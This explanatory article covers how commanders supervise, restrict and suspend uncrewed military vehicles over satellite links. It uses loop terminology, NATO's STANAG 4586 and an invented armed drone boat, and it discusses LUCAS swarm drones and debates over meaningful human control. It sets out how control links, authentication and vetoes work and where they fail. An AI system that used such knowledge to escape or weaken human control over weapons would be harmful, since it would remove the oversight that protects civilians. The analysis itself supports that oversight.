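# Human supervision of uncrewed military vehicles by satellite: monitoring, restricting and suspending autonomous missions

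## Uncrewed military vehicles and the satellite links that connect them to commanders

An uncrewed military vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with no crew on board. Armed forces use these vehicles to watch an area, carry supplies, fetch the wounded or attack, while the people responsible for them are a few kilometres away or on another continent. Over long distances, a satellite usually relays orders to the vehicle and sends back video and telemetry (data about the vehicle's position, condition and actions).

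Some of these vehicles need a person at the controls throughout. Others can follow a route, avoid obstacles and search an area by themselves, and a few can pick out a target and strike it. A commander who no longer steers such a vehicle may still watch it and override it by sending an order that replaces what it would otherwise do. Soldiers, lawyers and engineers have long disagreed about how much that power is worth when the vehicle carries weapons.

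### Steering, watching and letting go

In remote piloting, a person steers the vehicle continuously from a distance. In supervised autonomy, the vehicle carries out its task itself while a person watches and can intervene. In a third mode, no human can intervene, either because the designers provided no way to do so or because the vehicle has lost its link.

These describe how a vehicle is operating at a given time more than what type of machine it is. A pilot may take off by hand, let the aircraft cruise by itself between waypoints (points on the map it must pass through), and then lose contact with it behind a mountain. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes two American aircraft that differed in how much they did by themselves. Predator crews took off, landed and aimed the camera by hand, though the aircraft could fly itself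 between waypoints. The Global Hawk, built for reconnaissance, needed one keystroke to taxi, take off, photograph a planned list of places, return and land. Its "pilot" mostly exchanged messages with air traffic control and monitored telemetry.

For weapons, people use a second vocabulary, built on the "loop" of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives the meanings in American policy. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", it selects and engages targets itself, and the operator can monitor the engagement and halt it. With the human "out of the loop", it selects and engages targets without further intervention once somebody has activated it. (An engagement is the use of a weapon against a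 particular target, from selecting it to striking it.)

The loop terms describe a human's role in the engagement, not in steering the vehicle. A boat could navigate by itself for weeks and still have a human in the loop for every shot. A person in the loop may be unable to stop a strike after launch, and so can have less power to stop it than a person on the loop. The primer classes "fire and forget" missiles as in the loop because an operator chose the target, although the missile completes the attack using autonomous functions.

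Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, uses nearly the same three categories but counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. Under this definition, classifying a weapon requires knowing how well its supervision works in practice as well as how it is designed. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the loop is an appealing picture because it is simple, but questions the comfort people take from placing themselves in it or on it.

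### Why engineers gave up steering

The practice of supervising a machine instead of steering it grew out of plans for work in space. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth who moves a mechanical arm there sees the result late. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how such a delay affected the time people needed for a simple handling task. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators, without being told to, made a short movement, waited for the picture to catch up, and moved again. Ferrell called this strategy "move-and-wait" and could use trials without delay to predict how long a task would take when operators used it under delay.

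The cost is easy to estimate. If a task takes *T*₀ seconds without delay, and the operator pauses *n* times for a round trip of *d* seconds, the total is roughly

*T* ≈ *T*₀ + *n* × *d*

Fifty pauses, each as long as the Moon's signal delay, add a little over two minutes. The wait is tedious but bearable for the operator if the arm can hold still between movements.

A moving vehicle often cannot stop while its remote driver waits to see the effect of a command. With a lag of half a second, a truck at 50 kilometres an hour travels about seven metres before the driver sees it respond to the steering wheel. A driver who notices a drift to the left steers right, sees no change, and steers further right. Both corrections then take effect, and the truck veers too far right. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, describes the same problem with mechanical arms that push back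 against the operator's hand, where a delay in the push makes the whole process unstable.

In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a remote computer-controlled unit "capable of making limited decisions of its own but supervised from home base". The person sends a goal, such as a place to reach or an object to lift. The machine senses, acts and corrects itself on the spot, with almost no delay, and reports back. Engineers call this supervisory control.

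McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, a master's thesis under Sheridan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had people use a pair of simulated fingers to pick up a block on a screen and place it in a narrow hole. They could do everything by hand or call up three automatic routines for the delicate parts: grasping and lifting the block, searching for the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. While a routine ran, the computer ignored the operator's direct steering, but the operator could switch the routine off at any time and take over. McCandlish concluded that supervision had some advantages where the task was hard to do by direct control, though the subjects were three friends, so the evidence is only suggestive. The operators also did about as well with intermittent pictures as with continuous ones, which matters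 when a communications link has limited capacity. This result led McCandlish to suggest that several operators might share one channel.

Supervisory control is useful even over a link with no delay. Sheridan points out that a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person to an impending collision or a slipping load, and that one command station can supervise many machines. On a link with a delay, supervisory control keeps the delay from disturbing the steering, but every new instruction, including an instruction to stop, still arrives late.

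In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their arms and sensors, and produced a ten-level scale of how much control people hand over to a computer. Researchers still use it. At level 1 the person does everything. Over levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down and recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to refuse before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in what it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

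For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because a level 5 system attacks only if a person approves, while a level 6 system attacks unless a person vetoes it in time. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a mode on each side of this step. An operator must approve each launch in its semi-automatic mode, but has about 15 seconds to veto one in its automatic mode. They also draw on later work by Raja Parasuraman and others, who argued that a single number is too coarse because gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out can each have a different level. An uncrewed vehicle may well operate at level 8 for navigation and level 5 for its gun.

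### Over the horizon

Radio signals at the frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curvature limits their range. As a rule of thumb, this limit in kilometres is about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antennas' heights in metres. An aircraft at 3,000 metres can reach a ground antenna about 225 kilometres away. A boat with a four-metre mast loses contact with a 30-metre coastal tower after about 30 kilometres, and hills or buildings can cut off a ground vehicle much sooner. The standard American military data link described by the National Research Council had a direct range of 200 kilometres, beyond which the aircraft relied on satellites to relay commands and pictures. Seawater absorbs these signals, so an undersea vehicle must surface or raise an antenna before it can use a satellite.

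According to the Council, the channel up to the aircraft carried 200 kilobits per second, while the fastest channel down carried 274 megabits per second, more than a thousand times as much. An order to stop takes very little capacity, but the images a supervisor would need to decide whether to send it take up nearly all of the link. The Council expected American military satellites to fall short of demand and commercial satellites to fill part of the gap.

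Two kinds of satellite network carry most of the links between uncrewed vehicles and their commanders. A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth, so it appears stationary from the ground. Once a stationary antenna has found the satellite, it can keep pointing the same way. Three such satellites can cover nearly all of the globe outside the polar regions. However, each one serves a huge area, and all users in a beam share its capacity.

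Satellites in low orbit fly a few hundred to about 2,000 kilometres up. The American company SpaceX has thousands of them at roughly 500 kilometres in its Starlink network. At that height a satellite circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and crosses a user's sky in minutes, so the vehicle's terminal has to keep switching between satellites, and the network needs a great many of them to avoid gaps. But each beam covers only a small patch of ground, so the network can reuse the same frequencies in thousands of patches at once, which gives it far more total capacity. The shorter path also cuts the round trip between vehicle and supervisor from about half a second to a few hundredths of a second. Not all low-orbit networks have high capacity. The older Iridium network covers the whole Earth, including the poles, with 66 working satellites, but at much lower data rates.

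### A Reaper, a Humvee and a boat

The MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, is a familiar example of an aircraft piloted remotely by satellite. A pilot and a sensor operator sit at a base such as Creech in Nevada while the aircraft circles over another continent. The autopilot can hold a course, but the crew directs the flight and aims the camera, and the aircraft releases a weapon only when the crew commands it.

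In September 2026 Ukraine was fitting Humvees, old American military trucks, with a remote-driving kit called Kaban. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Armed Forces Receive Kaban Remote-Control System for Off-Road Vehicles* (2026) reports that the kit does not alter the vehicle's structure and lets soldiers switch quickly between manual and remote driving. Starlink is the main link, with radio control and analogue video as an alternative, and the vehicle makes an emergency stop if communications fail. It is used for evacuation and supply. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania desarrolla un kit para convertir los veteranos humvees estadounidenses en drones* (2026) adds that the operator follows the roads on a digital map and can correct manually for false GPS signals.

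It is less clear how much of the driving a Kaban Humvee can do itself. PCWPlus's Hungarian report *Az ukrán katonaság távirányítású gépeket csinált a Humvee-kből* describes operators either giving general instructions based on GPS or taking direct control, which would put the truck partly under supervised autonomy. Militarnyi mentions only routes on a map and a display of the vehicle's projected path, which are driver aids. PCWPlus also reports that Ukraine's army owns more than 5,000 Humvees, a total that includes unconverted vehicles.

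The *Sea Hunter*, a trimaran about 40 metres long that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in 2016, is an example of supervised autonomy. People give it a destination and monitor it while it finds its own way and avoids other ships under the international collision rules. It has sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with nobody aboard, apart from brief visits by technicians from an escort vessel. It carried no weapons. A boat of this kind keeps going when its supervisors look away. To change what it is doing, a person has to notice that a change is needed, decide what to do and get a message to the boat.

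Ukraine now has several thousand ground robots, according to *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026), and Starlink has let operators stay connected to them for far longer than ordinary radio did. In the United States, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November 2026, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts is meant to be in initial operation by 1 October 2027, although Congress must authorise a new command of this rank.

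Many of the armed robots in Ukraine still have operators at the controls. Noone describes an attack near Dobropillya in which operators used three aircraft and two ground vehicles, all with machine guns, to kill five Russian soldiers. Such attacks depend on links to the operators, which are also their weak point. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone to expect Ukraine to work hard on machines that can work without these links. As vehicles take over more of the engagement, the remote human's role shrinks from choosing each target to watching and, if necessary, stopping the engagement.

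Governments and campaigners disagree about whether being able to stop an uncrewed vehicle remotely gives people "meaningful human control" over who is attacked. Under this standard, people must have real rather than nominal control over the use of force, but what that requires is disputed. Some hold that a person who watches the vehicle and can stop it has enough control. Others answer that being able to stop an attack is not the same as deciding to make it. Still others look for control mainly in the orders a commander gives before launch.

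## How a commander monitors, restricts and suspends a mission

A commander who follows a vehicle by satellite knows only what it sends back and can change only what its software allows. The invented example below illustrates both limits.

A navy sends an armed drone boat to patrol a strait for 48 hours. The boat steers itself within a box 40 kilometres long and 15 kilometres wide. The edge of the box is a geofence, a boundary stored in the boat that it may not cross or fire beyond. The boat carries four short-range missiles and may attack only enemy missile boats. The commander who approved the mission is at a headquarters 1,500 kilometres away, where watch officers take turns monitoring the boat. Low-orbit satellites carry the main link, and a much slower satellite link is the backup.

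When the boat's software classifies a vessel as a missile boat, it reports this to headquarters, waits 30 seconds, and fires unless somebody stops it. The missile flies for up to 20 seconds and nobody can call it back. Launch is therefore the commitment point, the last moment at which a stop order can prevent the strike.

At any moment the software holds a set of actions that it may carry out without new human input, called the permission state. For the boat, the part that matters most is the rule for firing. The boat may launch a missile only if all of the following are true:

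- its weapons are enabled;
- the software has put the target in a permitted class;
- the boat and the target are both inside the patrol box;
- the 48 hours have not run out;
- 30 seconds have passed since the report, and no stop order has arrived.

An order that makes any one of these conditions false prevents a launch. But the second condition depends on the software's conclusion, which may be wrong. If the software mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat, the uncrewed boat can sink the fishing boat without breaking any of its rules, and only a person who notices in time can prevent it.

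### What the vehicle sends back

The boat's telemetry includes its position, speed and heading, its fuel, any faults, its planned route, the state of its missiles, its current permissions and the quality of the link. Its cameras supply photographs or video. The boat also sends a candidate target report for each vessel that might be a missile boat, with a position, a class, a confidence score and, if possible, a picture. At headquarters, all this appears on a map of the strait, with the patrol box, the boat's track and a symbol for every vessel the radar has found.

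Sending all data continuously would waste link capacity. NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2017) is the current edition of the standard that lets control stations and uncrewed aircraft from different NATO countries work together. The third edition, which it replaced, rations the link by marking each message as "push", "pull" or both. An aircraft sends push messages at intervals or when something happens, and pull messages only when the station asks. Its motion, its next waypoint, the condition of the link and fault alerts are push messages. The status of its weapons is a pull message, so a supervisor who wants to know it has to ask, or have the station ask automatically.

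These messages may not exceed 548 bytes, including the header. A message of that size takes about 1.8 seconds to send over a backup link of 2,400 bits per second. A 100-kilobyte photograph takes about five and a half minutes, and the link is too slow for live video.

When the drone boat falls back to its slow link, it first stops sending video. It then sends only low-resolution still pictures of candidate targets, and finally no pictures. It continues to send fault alerts, target reports and replies to orders, and reports its position less often. The map at headquarters may therefore look nearly normal after the pictures have stopped. The watch officer still reads "missile boat, 94 per cent" but can no longer check it against a picture. The navy could have the boat lose its permission to fire whenever it can't send pictures, but it would also have to decide how the boat regains that permission.

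The watch officer also needs to know how old each item is. A missile boat at 40 knots covers more than a kilometre in a minute, so a symbol that is a minute old may be that far from the boat's actual position. In the third edition, NATO recommended a time stamp in every message but did not require one.

The boat logs what it detects, how it classifies each vessel, which orders it receives and what it does. It sends short entries during the patrol and stores the rest, including the full sensor recordings, on board for download in port, so investigators have only the short entries if the boat sinks.

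### The orders, from mildest to strongest

The table shows how each order would affect the drone boat if its commander gave only that order. The last column is this navy's rule, and another navy might divide the authority differently.

| Order | What the boat may no longer do | What keeps running | Who may give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change route | Follow its old route | Search and attacks along the new route | Watch officer |
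| Shrink the geofence | Enter the removed area or fire into it | Patrol, search and attacks in the remaining area | Watch officer |
| Remove a target class | Attack missile boats, its only permitted targets | Patrol, tracking and reporting | Watch officer |
| Forbid weapons | Fire at anything, whatever its class | Patrol, tracking and reporting | Watch officer |
| Hold position | Leave a small circle, except to avoid a collision | Search, reporting and attacks | Watch officer |
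| Return | Patrol or fire | Navigation home, collision avoidance, telemetry | Commander |
| End the mission | Anything the mission allowed; the engine stops and the missiles lock | Lights, position reports, radio receiver | Commander, in two steps |

The ranking is approximate, because some orders limit movement and others limit force. A boat ordered to "hold position" can still sink a ship that comes within range, even though that order sounds stronger than "forbid weapons". To suspend the whole mission, the watch officer has to send both orders, unless the designers have combined them in one button.

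Suspending a single engagement may not prevent another attack on the same vessel. Suppose the uncrewed boat reports a missile boat, but the watch officer sees a fishing boat in the picture and presses "stop" with ten seconds left in the countdown. If the order cancels only that countdown, the software may misidentify the vessel again a minute later and start another. A safer design bars the boat from attacking that vessel until a person lifts the restriction. A more cautious watch officer might forbid the boat to use weapons at all, since the software may well misidentify other fishing boats too.

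How a vehicle can stop depends on its type. A boat can drift and a truck can brake, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. NATO's equivalent of "hold" for aircraft is a loiter, which can be a circle, a racetrack, a figure of eight or a hover. The strongest order, flight termination, requires two separate messages, one to arm the system and one to carry out the termination, so that a single mistaken keystroke can't bring down an aircraft. A ground vehicle may return by retracing its own path. UPI reported in 2013 that Lockheed Martin had demonstrated this function, along with driving to a chosen point, on a vehicle controlled by satellite from 200 miles away. The operators steered the vehicle remotely on one simulated mission and gave it a preplanned route on another, so the same link served both remote piloting and supervised autonomy.

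Some overrides also expire. In NATO's third edition, a station can override an aircraft's height, speed or heading either indefinitely or only until the next waypoint, when the aircraft returns to its stored plan. An override that expires is convenient for avoiding a storm but would be dangerous for restricting attacks, because the vehicle would regain a permission without anyone deciding to restore it.

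A commander can also set limits on a task in advance. Under the same edition, a station can send an aircraft a task with conditions, such as doing it after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9. The aircraft replies whether it can meet each condition. It must also report if circumstances change during the flight so that it will skip a task it was going to do, or do one it was going to skip. A report that it will do a task it was going to skip is more important to a supervisor, since it may be the only notice that the aircraft is about to do something it had ruled out.

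NATO's list of common messages includes one for defining an area and one for commanding weapons and other stores, but none for removing a class of target. A manufacturer whose aircraft can choose among classes would have to add its own message, and another country's station might need extra software to send it.

### How the vehicle knows whom to obey

The boat has to authenticate each order, which means checking that the order came from the boat's own headquarters and that nobody altered it on the way. Typically, the station uses a secret key to compute a short code from the contents of the order, and the boat uses its own secret key to check that the code matches the order. A counter or time stamp inside the order keeps the boat from obeying it again later. In the third edition of STANAG 4586, every aircraft and station has an identification number that begins with a country code, but NATO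 left encryption to other documents.

Authentication shows which station sent an order, but not whether the person at the keyboard had the authority to give it, so the station needs its own log-ins and rules. In the drone-boat example, the watch officer can take permissions away, but only the commander can give them back. This is because a mistaken restriction loses the navy some hours of patrol, while a mistaken permission can get people killed. However, a watch officer who wrongly forbids weapons as a real missile boat approaches may not reach the commander in time to restore the permission.

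An acknowledgement is a reply confirming that an order has arrived. In NATO's third edition, the sender can request one by setting a single bit in the message. The reply does not show that the aircraft has carried out the order, so the station has to check a separate report of the aircraft's current mode. A display should show "received" when the acknowledgement arrives and "stopped" only once the telemetry confirms it, because showing "stopped" earlier could mislead a supervisor.

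If no acknowledgement comes, the supervisor can't tell whether the order failed to arrive or the reply got lost. The natural response is to resend the order, which is harmless if receiving it twice has the same effect as receiving it once. Repeating "forbid weapons" is harmless, but a boat that receives "turn 20 degrees left" twice turns 40 degrees. Designers can avoid this problem by making orders state the desired result, such as "steer due north", instead of the change.

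Two headquarters may also want to control the same vehicle. Under NATO's third edition, a station keeps control until it gives up control, breaks the connection, or is overridden by another station. The override fails if the first station is asserting one too. Software can apply this rule, but it can't determine which headquarters should have control, and NATO left that to each country's command arrangements.

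### How NATO grades control

STANAG 4586 has five "levels of interoperability", which describe what a station can do with an aircraft that may belong to someone else:

1. It receives the aircraft's pictures or other sensor data indirectly, through another station.
2. It receives them directly from the aircraft.
3. It controls and monitors the payload, meaning the cameras, other sensors or weapons.
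4. It controls and monitors the aircraft itself, except for launch and recovery.
5. It controls and monitors launch and recovery.

In the third edition, the levels are independent of one another, although their numbering suggests that each includes the ones below it. A station with Level 4 can fly the aircraft but can't aim its camera or release its weapons unless it also has Level 3. NATO's companion guide, however, describes Level 5 as Level 4 plus launch and recovery. At Levels 3 to 5, a station can also have permission to monitor but not to control.

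These levels of control affect who can stop an attack. A station with only Level 3 control could withhold a weapon but not bring the aircraft home. A station with only Level 4 control could turn the aircraft around but not send commands to its weapons, although NATO lets whoever controls the aircraft demand control of its payload. An officer with permission only to monitor can see an attack developing but has to telephone somebody who can send orders to the aircraft.

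The levels measure access, unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, which measure how much a person has handed over to a computer. Someone with full control under STANAG 4586 may be steering the aircraft by hand or may have given it a route and left the controls. NATO did not define how skilled operators must be or how a force should organise its operations. The standard also covers only aircraft, so the navy in the example would need something else for its boat. It has still been influential, and U.S. Army specifications for the drones the Army had between about 2006 and 2024 use a command protocol based on it.

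### One station for several vehicles

Armed forces would like one person to supervise many vehicles, whereas the Reaper has two people for one aircraft. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, studied what that one person would need. They interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed systems in four groups, using each group's results to prepare the next interviews. They listed the tasks involved in running a mission, then asked which tasks were done by people and which by machines at the time, and which each should do in future. Finally, they worked out what information people and machines would have to exchange.

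They expected the supervisor to monitor the goals and progress of several missions, instead of monitoring vehicles and sensors as operators had done. Displays at the time did not meet operators' needs even for a single vehicle, and an attempt to have one crew fly several Predators had only limited success. They also warned against adding software to monitor the other software, because the supervisor would then have to monitor the added software as well.

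A station for several vehicles might have a shared map, a list of vehicles with the most urgent at the top, and a panel for the vehicle the supervisor selects. The station could sort the list by NATO's alert categories. A warning needs immediate action, a caution needs immediate attention but no immediate action, and an advisory needs neither. NATO also let stations hide details until the operator asks for them. When a warning light for an engine flashes, the operator clicks on it, and the aircraft's own software supplies a page about that engine.

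If the navy sends ten drone boats into the strait instead of one, the watch officer needs to be able to address an order to one boat, some or all. "Forbid weapons, all boats" is quick and hard to get wrong. "Forbid weapons, boat 7" is better if the other nine are behaving properly, but the officer has to pick the right boat within 30 seconds. If two boats report targets at once, the officer has the same 30 seconds to judge both pictures. How well people cope with that depends on human attention, and no screen layout can settle it.

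### The LUCAS drone

One stated aim for the American LUCAS (Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), a recent one-way attack drone, is for one person to supervise many of them. The drone is about three metres long and explodes on impact. Its makers reverse-engineered it from Iran's Shahed-136, and each costs roughly $35,000, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, reports that American forces first used it in combat in the opening strikes of their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon wants to be able to make more of them near the front. Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, reports a $9 million contract for a company to prove it can build them at remote locations.

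Some LUCAS drones have satellite terminals. TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* identified two versions in Pentagon photographs of 23 November 2025, a plain one and one that appears to have a movable camera on its nose and a small satellite antenna on its back. A spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told TWZ that the drone could operate beyond line of sight. Another official said it was capable of "autonomous coordination".

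The terminals' role in controlling the rest of a group is less certain. TWZ argues that drones with terminals can relay orders and data to simpler ones nearby over short-range radio, so a handful of terminals would let an operator control a whole swarm from almost anywhere. The relay is technically plausible and consistent with the official statements, but TWZ's reporters inferred it from the photographs. They also inferred from the photographs that operators can redirect the drones against moving targets. If they are right about the relay, losing a few of the drones with terminals would leave the remaining drones without a supervisor.

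The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that developers paired the LUCAS drone with a Viasat system and with SpaceX's Starlink or its military counterpart, Starshield. Reuters could not determine which satellite links American forces used during the fighting in Iran. The choice matters because the company that supplies the link sets its price and conditions. One of the sources also said that a start-up called Noda provides "orchestrator" software that lets one person control several systems.

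In May 2026 the Pentagon chose a second company's software for the LUCAS drones. Shield AI (2026) announced that its Hivemind program would let groups of the drones coordinate and adapt to changing conditions, and that one operator would command a swarm in a demonstration that autumn. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* puts the planned swarm at ten or more drones. The Pentagon office in charge did not answer Breaking Defense's questions about the timetable or whether other companies were taking part.

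According to Newdick, the operator of a Hivemind swarm can override it, redirect it or change its objectives at any time, and humans keep authority over decisions to strike. However, Hivemind had not yet flown on LUCAS when Newdick described it, and it is unclear when the human makes the decision to strike. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told Newdick that a human always makes the moral decision to use lethal force. He compared this to launching a cruise missile, after which the AI helps make sure the decision "gets fulfilled". By that comparison, a human could make the decision at launch, hours before impact, with no further approval needed.

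"At any time" can also only mean while the link works, and Newdick lists continuing a mission despite jamming or a lost link among the software's advantages. With that ability, a drone can complete an attack that its operator has just decided to stop, because the order can't reach it. Even if the operator does get through, a one-way attack drone isn't designed to return, so the operator may have to send it somewhere it can crash without hurting anyone.

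## The view that watching and being able to stop the vehicle is enough

On this view, a commander who sends out a vehicle, monitors its progress and can stop it has authority over what it does, even without approving each shot. If a supervisor could have stopped an attack but let it continue, a human allowed it. Supporters hold that this is enough for meaningful human control.

American practice fits this view. Newdick reports that the US military currently demands a person "in or on the loop" for potentially deadly actions. Under this rule a veto is enough, because a weapon with a person on the loop attacks unless that person objects. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets a looser standard of appropriate levels of human judgment. Breaking Defense (2026) observed that enthusiasts and sceptics of military AI agree that people must control uncrewed weapons, but agree much less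 on how.

*For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* (Schwencke, 2026) defends the American preference for a human on the loop as "more than a normative one". On this view, armed forces would have reasons to keep their weapons under human supervision even if they set ethics aside.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, states that human command must be able to "initiate, monitor, intervene, redirect or terminate action". Together, the commander of the drone boat in the strait and the watch officers can do all five. They approved the patrol, follow it on the map, and can stop a countdown, move the patrol box or end the mission.

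### The comparison with soldiers

Supporters of control by veto ask why a machine should need closer control than a patrol working under the same kind of orders. An officer who sends a patrol into a village gives it a purpose and some limits, listens to its reports on the radio, and calls it back if things go wrong, but doesn't approve every shot it fires. Armed forces call this mission command, and the officer is still considered to be in control of the patrol even though its members decide for themselves when to shoot.

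Commanders of soldiers also rely on evidence they can't check. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, and Ramos immediately contacted the commander and took responsibility for the decision. A person can therefore wrongly approve an attack even with better evidence than most satellite supervisors will have.

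Ramos, however, concludes from it that software should help people make lethal decisions in close ground combat but should never make them. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. A strait full of fishing boats is more cluttered than the open ocean but less cluttered than a city street.

The comparison also leaves out the soldiers' own judgment. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that armed forces ask officers and soldiers to use independent judgment in very narrow circumstances, and that this protects against mistakes and illegal orders from above. A gunner who sees nets on the deck of a supposed missile boat can hold fire and report back. If the drone boat's software misreads the same vessel, nobody on board can correct it. The watch officer's veto has to catch mistakes that a crew would have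 caught first, so it has to be more dependable than an officer's power to recall a patrol.

A closer comparison is Aegis, the radar and missile system on many American warships. It can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, far too many for a captain to consider individually. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the commander combines settings to suit the threats the ship expects. The system can operate at four levels of autonomy, so the commander may let it act more freely against one kind of threat and keep a person in the loop for another. Aegis is a long-standing example of human command over a weapon that can fire without approval for each target. But its commander is on the ship, beside the crew and their displays, and doesn't need a satellite to control the weapon.

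### Calling a weapon back

The practical argument for keeping a link to a weapon is that a person watching it can recall it when circumstances change. Nobody can recall an ordinary missile that has no link. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes munitions that can complete the entire attack sequence by themselves once a person has fired them.

The ability to recall a weapon matters more when the weapon is slow. Newdick puts the range of the LUCAS attack drone at about half that of the Shahed-136, or roughly 800 kilometres. At an assumed speed of 180 kilometres an hour, the drone would take nearly four and a half hours to fly that far, while a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would take less than one. In that time, a bus full of civilians may stop beside the target, or two governments may agree to a ceasefire. An operator with a working link can then divert the drone.

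Suppose a ceasefire begins 20 hours into the drone boat's patrol. The watch officer sends "forbid weapons", the boat confirms, and it spends the remaining 28 hours only watching the strait. Without a link, it would remain ready to sink the ships of a country that had stopped fighting. But the veto cannot stop a missile the boat has already fired.

This argument shows that a weapon is better watched than unwatched, but not that watching is enough. A person who fires an ordinary missile has usually chosen its target just before, whereas the drone boat may choose its own target two days after the commander approved the patrol. Its supervisors need the veto partly because no human has yet considered the ship it has chosen. Some newer cruise missiles also have links that let people redirect them in flight, so recall is not unique to uncrewed vehicles.

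Keeping a vehicle linked to an operator also has military disadvantages. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from another Washington think tank, calls dependence on a continuous link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Newdick adds that keeping a person in or on the loop can slow a swarm down and make it more vulnerable, and expects the debate to intensify as adversaries do without this restriction. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that forces will need autonomous systems to survive, because tired human operators can't keep constant pressure on an enemy. CSIS and Schwencke could both be right, since the link can be both a vehicle's weakest part and the only way to recall it.

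### Officers and manufacturers who rely on supervision

Some of the best evidence that supervision works comes from the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Search (2026), the first Air Force pilot to operate one of them, the YFQ-42A, describes the experience in *A Rulebook for Surprises* and compares the job to handling a dog. On the first live flight with the shared autonomy software, the aircraft had to hold a height and speed inside a set area and decide which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search ordered it onto a heading planned in advance to lower the risk of a collision. The veto worked, although this was a controlled test with an expert on call.

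Search missions also show why supervision appeals to armed forces. One person could potentially manage hundreds of aircraft patrolling fixed areas, whereas a pilot landing an aircraft with a joystick can handle only one.

Other Air Force officers described their approach at a February 2026 panel, recorded in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Brigadier General David Epperson said that trials with a human on the loop help the service find out whether operators can trust the software. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen said that the experimental unit treats the software much like a student pilot, giving it harder tasks only after it shows that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft. In flight, a pilot in a crewed aircraft sends it commands from a tablet and gets feedback on whether it is following them. Jensen admitted that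 managing the extra aircraft is still mentally demanding, but he expects this to ease as the software improves.

However, a student pilot eventually flies without an instructor. These officers see supervision partly as a way to decide how much freedom to give the aircraft later, whereas under the view that a veto is enough, someone must keep watching.

New Space Economy's *How Satellite Services Are Used by Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes a similar case at sea, in which an uncrewed vessel crossed the Atlantic while a US Navy team monitored it around the clock and tested its communications throughout the voyage. The voyage is good evidence that people can watch a boat for a whole ocean crossing, but it provides little evidence about whether they could judge a target within 30 seconds.

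Mobility Engineering's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat* presents the views of General Atomics, which makes the YFQ-42A. The company says future operators will press a button and the aircraft will take off, search an area and decide what is worth reporting. The aircraft won't need a constant link, because they will transmit only when necessary. Humans will still authorise the use of weapons. This is a company's description of aircraft it hopes to sell, and much of it concerns an imagined future battle. Shield AI's assurance that a human always makes the moral decision to use lethal force is also the company's own account of its policy.

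The flight tests and the ocean crossing support supervising a vehicle's movements by veto, but they are not direct evidence that a veto is enough for an attack. Those who would let a vehicle fire on the same terms need a further argument. Search expects the software one day to control the aircraft from engine start to the return to base, except for choosing targets and using weapons. General Atomics also requires a person to approve the release of weapons.

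### The argument in four steps

That argument runs as follows:

1. A human chose the mission and its limits.
2. A human receives evidence if the mission is going wrong.
3. That human can stop it.
4. So failing to stop it is also a human decision.

Each step depends on a condition, and the drone boat meets some of these conditions better than others.

Choosing the limits gives the commander control only if the vehicle applies them as the commander intended. The boat can apply the edges of its patrol box and the 48-hour limit almost exactly, because they are numbers. How well it applies "attack only missile boats" depends on how its software classifies vessels. Even a geographical limit can have unexpected effects. Search gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. The software might cut across the corner to cover more ground instead of following the new boundary.

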